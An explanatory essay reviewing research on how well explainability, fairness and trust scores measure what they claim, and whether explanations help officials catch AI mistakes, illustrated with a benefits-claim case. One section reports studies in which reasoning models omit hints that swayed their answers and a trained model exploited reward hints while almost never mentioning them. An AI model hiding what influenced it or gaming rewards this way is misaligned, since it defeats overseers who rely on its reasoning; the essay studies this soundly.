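| Hypothesis | Results support well-founded claims about the construct | Explanations read from a points table outscore approximations |
| Consequential | Using the measure has acceptable effects | Companies do not start designing explanations just to pass |

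Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree. They also warn that agreement between measures can be misleading. Two tools that predict reoffending might give similar scores because both use arrests as a proxy for crimes. The agreement would then hide a shared flaw, since police sometimes arrest innocent people and many crimes lead to no arrest.

Some constructs are also contested, meaning that people disagree about what they are. Fairness is the standard example. No single score can capture every view of it, so whoever reports a fairness score should state which view it measures.

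### Explanations that ignored the model

Some of the best-known evidence against explanation methods comes from image recognition. A saliency map is meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network's output. Researchers had often judged these maps by how sensible they looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer et al., 2018) tested whether the maps depended on the network at all.

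"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether maps of the image regions that influence a neural network's output depend on what the network has learned. The test replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down. A faithful map should change greatly, because this erases everything the network learned. Maps from simple gradients and GradCAM changed, but those from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM did not.

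Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop still produced plausible maps that highlighted most of a handwritten digit. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model. A person who saw a neat outline of a bird might conclude that the network had recognised the bird's shape, but the method would have drawn much the same outline for a network that recognised nothing.

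The 2018 result applies to particular methods, and later researchers also questioned the test itself. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight-randomisation test depends on the images and the task. Its experiments used images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backprop passed these modified checks, and they gave no reason to prefer simple gradients. A buyer who had rejected Guided Backprop because of the 2018 result might therefore have relied on a poor test.

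### Methods that disagree, and scores that disagree about them

Explanation methods can all depend on the model and still give different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. One interviewee recalled a loan denial where the applicant's bankruptcy counted towards denial in one explanation and against denial in another.

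The researchers then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. One neural network predicted the risk of reoffending from seven facts about each defendant, and each method ranked those facts by importance. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so a fact near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The disagreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the most important words in the same position. But two popular methods, LIME and a version of SHAP, agreed closely on images divided into regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

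In a separate study, 25 academics and industry practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. LIME approximates the model's behaviour near one input, while SHAP compares the input with a reference group. Because the methods measure different things, a conflict between them doesn't prove that either explanation is unfaithful. Faithfulness scores could help people choose between explanations if the scores agreed with each other.

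Recent work suggests that explainability, fairness and trust scores often don't measure what they are named after. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises research by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly with one another, and the method that ranked highest on one metric often ranked lowest on another. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd attribution method that can outscore leading methods on existing metrics. A metric lacks even face validity if an explanation designed to be wrong scores highest on it.

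Deletion tests are weak because the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. If a tester replaces only Dana's deposits with a typical figure, the result may be a claim that no real person would submit, and the system's response may reveal little about how it treats real claims. A test can also resemble the method it assesses. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) notes that LIME and one common faithfulness test work in similar ways, so LIME may score well partly because of that similarity.

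Even well-designed tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove for three established criteria in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. One of the three, *sufficiency*, measures how far the score drops when a tester keeps only the facts that the explanation names, and a small drop is better. Another, *comprehensiveness*, measures the drop when the tester removes those facts, and a large drop is better.

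Suppose a simpler system starts every claim at a risk score of 0.10. It adds 0.50 if deposits exceed declared income, if deposits have risen since last year, or if both are true. It adds another 0.20 for a recent move. All three facts apply to Dana, so her score is 0.80. One explanation names only the gap between her deposits and her declared income, and another names only her move.

| | Explanation names the gap | Explanation names the move |
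|---|---|---|
| Score with only that fact | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Drop (sufficiency, lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Score without that fact | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Drop (comprehensiveness, higher is better) | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The gap ranks first on sufficiency because it alone accounts for most of the score. The move ranks first on comprehensiveness because removing the gap changes nothing as long as the rise in deposits remains. The results differ because the two criteria test different claims about what people should learn from the explanation, and neither result is a measurement error.

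Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a real but incompletely specified requirement, and that people have to justify how they complete it. They examine the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which have to list the principal reasons. They find that this setting justifies some of the choices in one bank's proposed procedure for selecting reasons but does not settle others. So when the benefits office chooses a faithfulness test, it partly determines which reason Dana gets.

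### When the provider chooses the explanation

An engineer looking for a bug wants the explanation that reveals most about the model. A benefits office that expects Dana to appeal may prefer one that is hard to dispute. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, base their argument on this difference. They call a setting cooperative if everyone involved wants the same thing and adversarial if the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. Their argument runs as follows:

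1. A complicated model has no unique true reason for an output that an explanation method could discover.
2. Many methods and settings are therefore defensible, and they give different explanations.
3. In an adversarial setting, the provider can choose the explanation that suits it best.
4. An outside examiner cannot show that the choice was wrong, because there is no correct explanation to compare it with.

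The provider can influence an explanation by choosing the method, its settings, the model or the reference data. For example, the attribution table in Dana's file compares her with all claimants. Suppose the company instead compared her only with people who had also moved recently, and who otherwise resembled the other claimants. Their average score would be 0.47, and the table would attribute nothing to her move, because everyone in the comparison had moved.

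| Fact in the file | Compared with all claimants | Compared with recent movers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Deposits exceed declared income | +0.38 | +0.38 |
| Moved house in the past six months | +0.17 | 0.00 |
| Earlier claim without problems | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Dana's score | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Both columns are arithmetically correct, but only the first would show Dana, or a journalist who collected such letters, that the system penalises people for moving.

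Counterfactual explanations give a provider even more choice. In an experiment on a standard credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. They also trained two models on medical data. The models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, yet their explanations could differ considerably even where the predictions matched. A company could therefore pick between two equally accurate models according to whose explanations looked better. Researchers have also shown that a provider can deliberately make a biased system's explanations look innocuous.

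Regulators have done little to narrow the choice. In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) reviewed policies and standards in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that they often relied on coarse notions of explanation, partly because there is no agreement on what makes an explanation valid.

Bordt and colleagues advise examiners to ignore the provider's explanations and test the system's decisions themselves. An auditor could enter Dana's claim with and without the recent move and see the risk score change, whichever table the company preferred. The researchers acknowledge that this test closely resembles an explanation method, but the auditor designs it and has no reason to hide the result. It also requires access to the system, which Dana does not have. Their criticism therefore applies mostly to explanations a provider offers in its own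 defence, and much less to scores calculated by an independent auditor.

### Whether language models report what influenced them

The same question applies to a language model's written reasoning. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, found that there are still few metrics designed for explanations in ordinary language. One test is to add something to the prompt that is meant to influence the model's answer, then check whether the model mentions it.

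*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledges hints that influence their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. There were six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, the hint had probably caused the change. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

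In another experiment, researchers trained a model in six artificial environments where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that still earned a reward. The model learned to exploit the hints in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six environments it mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

These figures come from hints that a model could follow without working anything out. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested harder ones in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When the models needed several steps of reasoning to use a hint, their written reasoning nearly always revealed that they had used it. In the benefits office, written reasoning could therefore be a good record of a complicated calculation and still leave out a simple influence, such as a recent change of address. An auditor can treat a suspicious sentence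 in the reasoning as evidence of a problem, but shouldn't treat the lack of one as evidence that there is no problem.

An auditor also cannot assume that results for one model will hold for the next. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, roughly how well people can detect problems by reading a model's reasoning, had decreased.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, proposes using a language model only to extract the facts from a claim, and leaving the decisive reasoning to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. Experts would choose the variables in advance, including employment status, income and residency. Someone who disagreed with a decision could then challenge a particular variable or link, which would be part of the actual reasoning and not an approximation of it.

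This would solve much of the faithfulness problem for the network's part of the decision. But Leonelli acknowledges that translating ordinary language into the network's variables is still an unsolved problem. Dana's case could easily go wrong during that translation. If the language model records her brother's loan as income, the network's reasoning will be clear but based on a false fact.

### Why fairness measures conflict

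The best-known dispute over conflicting fairness measures concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Julia Angwin and colleagues found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high risk more often than it did white defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that black and white defendants with a high-risk rating were equally likely to reoffend. Jacobs and Wallach explain that a tool like COMPAS cannot satisfy both standards if the groups reoffend at different rates.

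Alexandra Chouldechova derived the conflict from a simple identity in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). It uses four quantities:

- The base rate is the share of a group who reoffend.
- Precision is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not rate high risk.
- The false-positive rate is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool rates high risk anyway.

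The first three determine the fourth:

False-positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose a tool that predicts reoffending has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of group A reoffends and only a fifth of group B does.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
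| Reoffenders rated high risk (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high risk but do not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The third row follows from the precision, because 400 is 80 per cent of 500 and 160 is 80 per cent of 200. A high-risk rating is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in both. Yet among people who will not reoffend, it is four times as likely to rate someone in group A high-risk as someone in group B. A developer could make the false-positive rates equal only by letting the precision or the miss rate differ between the groups. The conflict would disappear if the base rates were equal or if the tool gave no wrong high-risk ratings.

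Base rates are themselves measurements. COMPAS counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. If police are more likely to arrest members of group A for the same behaviour, then part of the difference between 50 and 20 per cent reflects policing. A tool could match those figures exactly and still reproduce the bias in the arrests.

Someone therefore has to choose a measure and answer for the choice. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes like the one over COMPAS are about values, and that presenting them as mathematics hides the choice from the people it affects most. The benefits office chose to require similar error rates for older and younger claimants. Its system met that requirement, but its refusals of older people were more than twice as likely to be wrong as its refusals of younger people, so an older claimant could reasonably ask who had decided that this was fair.

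Comparing groups also leaves out much of what people mean by fairness. Some people think fairness requires treating similar individuals alike, but they can disagree about who is similar. Dana resembles a claimant who hid €500 a month in wages if only the amount of money matters, but she resembles someone with no extra income if its source matters. Other people care about the procedure, including whether Dana had a chance to explain her deposits, which a comparison of error rates doesn't measure.

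### Trust and appropriate reliance

A trust questionnaire may accurately record how officials feel about a system, but those feelings aren't evidence that they use it well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is observable behaviour. Reliance is appropriate if people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Someone may distrust a system but have to rely on it, or trust it mainly because it tends to agree with them.

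Suppose three officials each review the same 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong:

| | Official A | Official B | Official C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, out of 7 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 0 | 60 | 6 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 0 | 10 | 54 |
| Catch rate | 0% | 60% | 6% |
| Correct final decisions | 900 | 950 | 852 |

Official A trusts the system completely and accepts every recommendation. Official B is moderately sceptical and good at finding mistakes. Official C dislikes the system and overrides 60 recommendations more or less at random. The office's pass mark for trust is 5, so only Official A meets it. Lowering the pass mark wouldn't help, because a trust score doesn't measure whether an official can distinguish good recommendations from bad ones.

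Even behavioural measures can mislead if researchers record only how often people agree with a system. Official A agrees with every recommendation and gets 90 per cent of decisions right, but only because the system is right 90 per cent of the time. Raees and Papangelis therefore looked for studies that objectively measured appropriate reliance, overreliance or underreliance (rejecting correct advice). They found 22, mostly from 2023 to 2025, which did not share a common set of measures. Twenty also included subjective ratings.

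Satisfaction ratings have a similar weakness. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that studies of explanations have relied heavily on ratings of satisfaction, trust and confidence, and cites a review warning that the satisfaction of people without relevant expertise may not reflect an explanation's quality. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used a software assistant that taught people chess concepts, and concluded that most explanations increase satisfaction whether or not they are good or even correct. If the same is true in the benefits office, the company could get higher ratings from officials by adding almost any explanation.

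### When a score becomes a target

Scores can also lose validity after people start using them. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. Jacobs and Wallach describe how this happened in American schools that judged teachers by changes in their students' test results. Some schools manipulated the scores, and teachers had an incentive to prepare students for the test at the expense of a broader education.

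Explanation scores are open to the same problem. Fake-CAM showed that an explanation can score well without being faithful. Agreement between explanation methods could be vulnerable too. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train models so that different methods agree more often. It offers this as a practical tool for developers and takes no position on how much post-hoc explanations are worth. If the benefits office accepted agreement as a sign of faithfulness and the company trained its system to produce it, the agreement would be weak evidence, because training could increase it without making the explanations more faithful.

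Defenders of scores can reply that these are arguments for better measurement. Schools still test students even though some teachers teach to the test, and researchers have begun to address several of the faults in explanation scores. There is usually no right answer to check an attribution against, but *XAI-Units* (2025) offers a benchmark of models whose workings are known, so researchers can tell what a correct attribution should look like. However, a method may pass on simple models and fail on the complicated ones that people need it for.

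*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a standard form for anyone who publishes a metric. The form has one entry for evidence that the metric is valid and another, "Gaming Risk", for ways to get a high score without improving the property the metric is supposed to measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree. The benefits office could adopt both ideas with little effort. It could also keep its test claims secret so that no company can prepare for them.

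These measures would make scores much better evidence for an auditor or a tribunal, but someone would still have to decide how high a score has to be. *Unifying VXAI* found that few explanation metrics come with a clear threshold for a good result. If the company reports a faithfulness score of 0.8, the office must decide whether that is good enough for refusing people housing support, and be ready to defend that decision to the people it refuses.

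## Whether explanations help people catch an AI system's mistakes

If the explanations scored perfectly on faithfulness, the official would know exactly what drove each of the 1,000 recommendations, but she would still have to find the 100 that are wrong. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on whether explanations help with this, mostly with paid participants recruited online. The results are easy to misread because explanations can improve people's decisions without helping them catch more of the AI's mistakes.

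### Noticing a mistake and being ready to accept

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who monitor AI. The theory separates two things that affect whether someone overrides a recommendation. Sensitivity is their ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and the criterion is how much doubt they need before overriding.

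The theory assumes that each file leaves the official with some amount of doubt. Wrong recommendations raise more doubt on average, but they overlap a lot with right ones. A right recommendation can look odd, and Dana's refusal looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know about the loan. On a graph, the doubts form two bell curves, one for right recommendations and one, further along, for wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely values spread around their average. At a d′ of 0, the curves coincide and the official can only guess. Her criterion is the amount of doubt beyond which she overrides a recommendation, drawn as a line across both curves.

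A researcher can calculate d′ from two rates:

d′ = z(share of wrong recommendations overridden) − z(share of right recommendations overridden)

Here z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 10 per cent becomes −1.28.

Suppose the official could review the same 1,000 recommendations without explanations, with explanations that mainly reassure her, or with explanations that help her find mistakes. She can only approve or refuse, so overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision.

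| | No explanations | Reassuring explanations | Revealing explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden, of 100 | 40 | 25 | 60 |
| Right recommendations overridden, of 900 | 90 | 45 | 90 |
| Recommendations accepted | 87% | 93% | 85% |
| Correct final decisions | 85% | 88% | 87% |
| Catch rate | 40% | 25% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.53 |

The reassuring explanations raise the official's accuracy from 85 to 88 per cent, but the share of the system's mistakes she catches falls from 40 to 25 per cent. She accepts 60 more recommendations than she did without explanations, of which 45 are right and 15 are wrong. Her accuracy can rise even though she catches fewer mistakes because the system is right nine times out of ten, so almost anything that makes her accept more of its recommendations will improve it.

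Her sensitivity barely changes, from −0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.03 without explanations to −0.67 − (−1.64) = 0.97 with the reassuring ones. If it had stayed at 1.03 while she became more willing to accept, she would have caught 27 mistakes instead of 25. Nearly all of the fall from 40 therefore comes from the change in her criterion.

The revealing explanations raise the share of the AI's mistakes she catches to 60 per cent, but they lead to slightly fewer correct decisions than the reassuring ones. Buyers who compared the two products by accuracy would choose the one with reassuring explanations, even though it makes her worse at catching mistakes.

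That choice could still be defensible if every wrong decision does the same harm, because the reassuring explanations leave 120 people with wrong decisions and the revealing ones leave 130. But the harms might differ if most of the official's mistaken overrides gave support to people who were not entitled to it, while most of the system's mistakes she missed denied it to people who were. Compared with having no explanations, the reassuring ones prevent 45 mistaken overrides but let through 15 more of the system's mistakes, so they do more harm than good if missing a mistake is over three times as bad as making a mistaken override.

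The office would make only 100 wrong decisions if the official accepted every recommendation. With a d′ of 1.03, she could hardly improve on that by choosing a better criterion. At best, she would override about nine recommendations, five of them wrong, and raise the number of correct decisions from 900 to about 902. This is a serious argument for removing her, but it depends on the system's low error rate, and a high explainability score does not strengthen it.

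The argument becomes stronger as systems improve. If only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, and the official still overrode 40% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones, as she did without explanations, she would catch 8 mistakes and make 98 new ones. To be useful, she would have to tell wrong recommendations from correct ones much more accurately, or override much less often.

### What explanations add to advice

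Haag's meta-analysis, the most recent synthesis of experiments on explanations, combines 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, the researchers compared separate groups of participants, and Haag measured performance as the share of correct decisions. To keep the results comparable, Haag left out studies in which people predicted the model's output.

The meta-analysis reports effects as standardised mean differences, meaning the gap between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation of participants' accuracy. Across about 4,589 participants, people who received AI advice with explanations were more accurate than people who received no advice, by 0.52 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). The advice alone could account for this improvement, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of explanations.

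The comparison that isolates explanations covers 7,706 participants, some of whom saw AI advice with explanations and some of whom saw AI advice alone. The difference was only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from poor randomisation or dropping participants after the experiment had begun. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. Leaving out the high-risk studies reduced the overall effect to 0.07, with an interval that included zero.

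The type of explanation made no clear difference either. Feature attributions, like the table in Dana's file, had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Haag suggests that an explanation's fit with the task matters more than its type. Results vary between studies, and much of the variation comes from a few unusual experimental conditions, so a particular explanation could work much better or worse than average.

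This is consistent with earlier research. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found no additional effect from adding explanations to AI predictions, although it covered only nine articles.

Neither synthesis can establish whether explanations help people find mistakes, because both measured overall performance. In the benefits office, the reassuring explanations raised accuracy but lowered the catch rate. An average effect of 0.09 could come from people catching slightly more mistakes, being more willing to accept advice that is usually right, or both.

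Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, made a tougher comparison by asking whether people and AI together did better than whichever did better alone, a result they call synergy. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, summarise and re-analyse that work, which covers 74 studies and 370 effect sizes. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two. It tended to do better where people were initially more accurate than the AI, and worse where the AI was more accurate. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence produced synergy.

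The official's results fit this pattern, since she makes 850 or 880 correct decisions with a system that would make 900 by itself. But people who do worse than the system alone can still benefit from its advice. If the official would get only 800 claims right without the advice, she would gain 50 or 80 correct decisions from it.

### Counting the mistakes people catch

Experiments that report results separately for right and wrong advice come closer to showing whether explanations help people catch mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw advertisements for 16 cars, with photographs, technical details and the asking price. A language model, GPT-5.1, gave advice on every car, and half of the participants also saw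 its explanations in ordinary language. Three car experts had determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that a quarter of the advice was wrong.

Explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants accepted from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. They did not help participants reject wrong advice. Participants overrode 40.0 per cent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference small enough to be chance. The share of correct decisions still rose by about three percentage points, because most of the advice was correct.

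A rough calculation from these averages gives a d′ of 0.27 without explanations and 0.35 with them, so participants were poor at telling right advice from wrong in either case. Mishra and colleagues found no reliable evidence that explanations affected acceptance of right and wrong advice differently, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest rise or fall in the catch rate.

The researchers also showed some participants what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone, as well as its overall advice. This raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8 to 74.7 per cent and reduced overriding of wrong advice from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent. By the same rough calculation, d′ was 0.31 without the extra information and 0.30 with it, so people became more willing to accept advice but no better at detecting mistakes.

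The change came from cars on which the two separate conclusions agreed, where revealing them cut the catch rate from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, although in this experiment the overall advice was wrong just as often when the conclusions agreed as when they differed. The official could make the same mistake if the system told her that its "income check" and "fraud check" both recommended refusing Dana, since both might have counted the loan as income.

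Participants' accuracy in the used-car experiment had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points. Haag's average effect of 0.09 standard deviations would therefore amount to about one percentage point, or ten more correct decisions in 1,000.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 participants to check eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and was wrong about half of them. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain, and a third saw only the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage. Everyone could open the two documents the model had relied on, which gave them a better chance of finding its mistakes.

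| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The differences between the groups in how often they used the AI were not statistically significant. The d′ calculated from these averages is about 1.0 in every group, well above the figures for used cars. The evidence may be the reason, but the tasks differ too much to be sure. Participants could either use the system's verdict or say that the claim needed more research, which is easier than overriding the system and can be chosen without noticing a mistake.

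The most interesting difference, in the last row, is that people who had explanations were much less likely to open all the evidence. Yet they used wrong verdicts about as often as the group without explanations. A defender of explanations could reasonably count this as a success, because an official with 2 minutes and 24 seconds per file would welcome a summary that saved her reading. But a summary might omit the one line that matters. In Dana's case, an official who skips the bank statement may never see who sent the €500.

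In both experiments, a language model generated arguments for its own answer, even when that answer was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of showing people more than one possible answer, using 191 difficult questions on which a language model, GPT-5-mini, had low confidence. When participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's own 37.7 per cent. Most of the gain came from questions on which the model's suggestions were right, where participants' accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. Where the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

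Xu and colleagues also point to a limit that no explanation can remove. Across a larger set of questions, people were right and the model wrong in only 8.9 per cent of cases. Telling the official that the system counted a loan as income won't help her much if she doesn't know the rule about loans.

### Making it cheaper to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) offers an account of why explanations so often fail. People can do a task themselves, check the AI's answer or simply accept it. Accepting takes no effort, so they will check only if it seems worth the trouble. In many experiments, checking the explanation took about as long as doing the task. For example, a person checking an AI's estimate of the calories in a meal might get a list of estimated calories for each ingredient, and would then have to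 judge every item.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express a similar idea as a formula. They assume that a person gains a reward for a right decision, suffers a penalty for a wrong one, and pays a cost in effort for working out the answer. She will accept the AI's answer if:

AI's chance of being right ≥ her own chance of being right − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

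Suppose the system has a 75 per cent chance of being right about a claim, and the official would have an 85 per cent chance if she investigated. She counts a right decision as 1 point, a wrong one as −1, and subtracts 0.3 for the effort of investigating. Accepting the system's answer is worth 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.50 points on average. Investigating is worth 0.85 − 0.15 − 0.30, or 0.40. She therefore accepts the answer, although she knows she would be more accurate if she investigated. If an explanation cut the effort to 0.1, investigating would be worth 0.60 and she would do it.

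The formula unrealistically assumes that people know these probabilities and calculate rationally. It is still useful because it shows that someone can overrely on AI without being lazy, biased or too trusting, as the official might if they have too many files.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a path led to, and a simulated AI suggested the right exit 80 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's supposed path highlighted on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no notable difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted wrong suggestions less often. Checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall is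 much quicker than solving a maze of that size.

In further experiments, the researchers varied how hard the explanations were to use. Some participants got the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up") and had to trace it on the maze themselves. Overreliance fell more when the explanation took less effort to follow. These results support the account better than the first experiment alone, because they show that the effort of checking mattered as well as the difficulty of the task.

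The mazes also gave explanations an unusual advantage, because every wrong answer came with an explanation that contained a visible mistake, such as a path through a wall. The attribution table in Dana's file has no such visible mistake. It lists her deposits as the main reason for refusal, exactly as it would for a claimant who had hidden €500 a month in wages.

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) generalizes this difference into a theory that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanations made verification possible. In the five where they did, people and AI together always did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanations mostly described how the model had reached its answer. People and AI together also did better than either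 alone in three of these, but it was unclear whether the explanations had contributed, because people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence did just as well.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified experiments whose results were already available. Researchers would have to classify explanations before testing them to find out how well the theory predicts success. It is also hard to say where verification begins, since Fok and Weld describe a spectrum from problems whose answers nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, to problems like mazes, whose solutions are easy to check.

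Their theory has an uncomfortable consequence for anyone who uses faithfulness scores as a proxy for oversight. They consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to whether people make better decisions about individual cases. Compare two explanations of Dana's refusal:

- "Deposits exceed declared income: +0.38. Moved house in the past six months: +0.17."
- "Counted as income: wages of €1,100 (bank statement, line 4) and a transfer of €500 from a private account (line 9)."

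Only the list of payments helps the official check the refusal, because she can look at line 9 and ask about the transfer even if the model didn't use that line. An engineer trying to find out why the system penalises people for moving house would need the attribution instead. So the company would need different tests for explanations that help engineers and those that help officials.

Benefits decisions seem well suited to explanations of this kind, because written rules and documents largely determine the right answer. But a decision may be right even if an official finds a mistake in its explanation. Fok and Weld note that a maze may have a valid path even if the one the AI drew goes through a wall. Likewise, the system might miscount Dana's wages when she was over the limit for some other reason. The official would then need time to work out the claim herself.

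Another way to make checking easier is to divide a question into parts and ask people only about the parts where the AI is unsure. Xu and colleagues also tested this, and found that it raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts but did not improve it on questions about whether someone was being deceptive. They suspect that the AI divided the deception questions by topic, which didn't help people judge whether anyone was lying. The benefits office might therefore get good results from asking the official to identify a single deposit, but poor results from asking her about fragments of a case that makes sense only as a whole.

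### Finding out who was right

People could also learn over time which explanations to distrust, but most experiments don't give them the chance. Berger and colleagues found that the typical study in the Vaccaro collection had one session, no practice and about 30 decisions, and never told participants whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions with this feedback.

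Berger and colleagues compared the results with and without it. They measured synergy as a standardised difference, so a negative figure means people and AI together did worse than the better of the two did alone.

| Conditions with explanations | Effect sizes | Average synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

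Synergy was clearly negative when people received explanations without feedback. When they received both, synergy tended to be positive, but the interval includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made little difference. This may be because explanations give people something to learn from. An official who discovers that three refusals based on "unexplained deposits" were wrong can start looking out for that phrase, which would be impossible if the system showed only "refuse".

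These results are correlational. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies that gave feedback may have had easier tasks, better explanations or more motivated participants. Berger and colleagues checked this by adding other study features to their analysis one at a time, and the direction of the effects stayed the same. They say, however, that only experiments that vary feedback directly could show that it causes the improvement. The estimate for explanations with feedback comes from just 24 effect sizes, so a few new studies could change it considerably.

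Even if feedback works, it might not work by helping people detect the AI's mistakes. In three studies with data on individual decisions, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI over time if they had informative signals to learn from. This would raise the joint performance of person and AI, but a person can achieve that partly by accepting more of the AI's outputs, whether or not they are correct.

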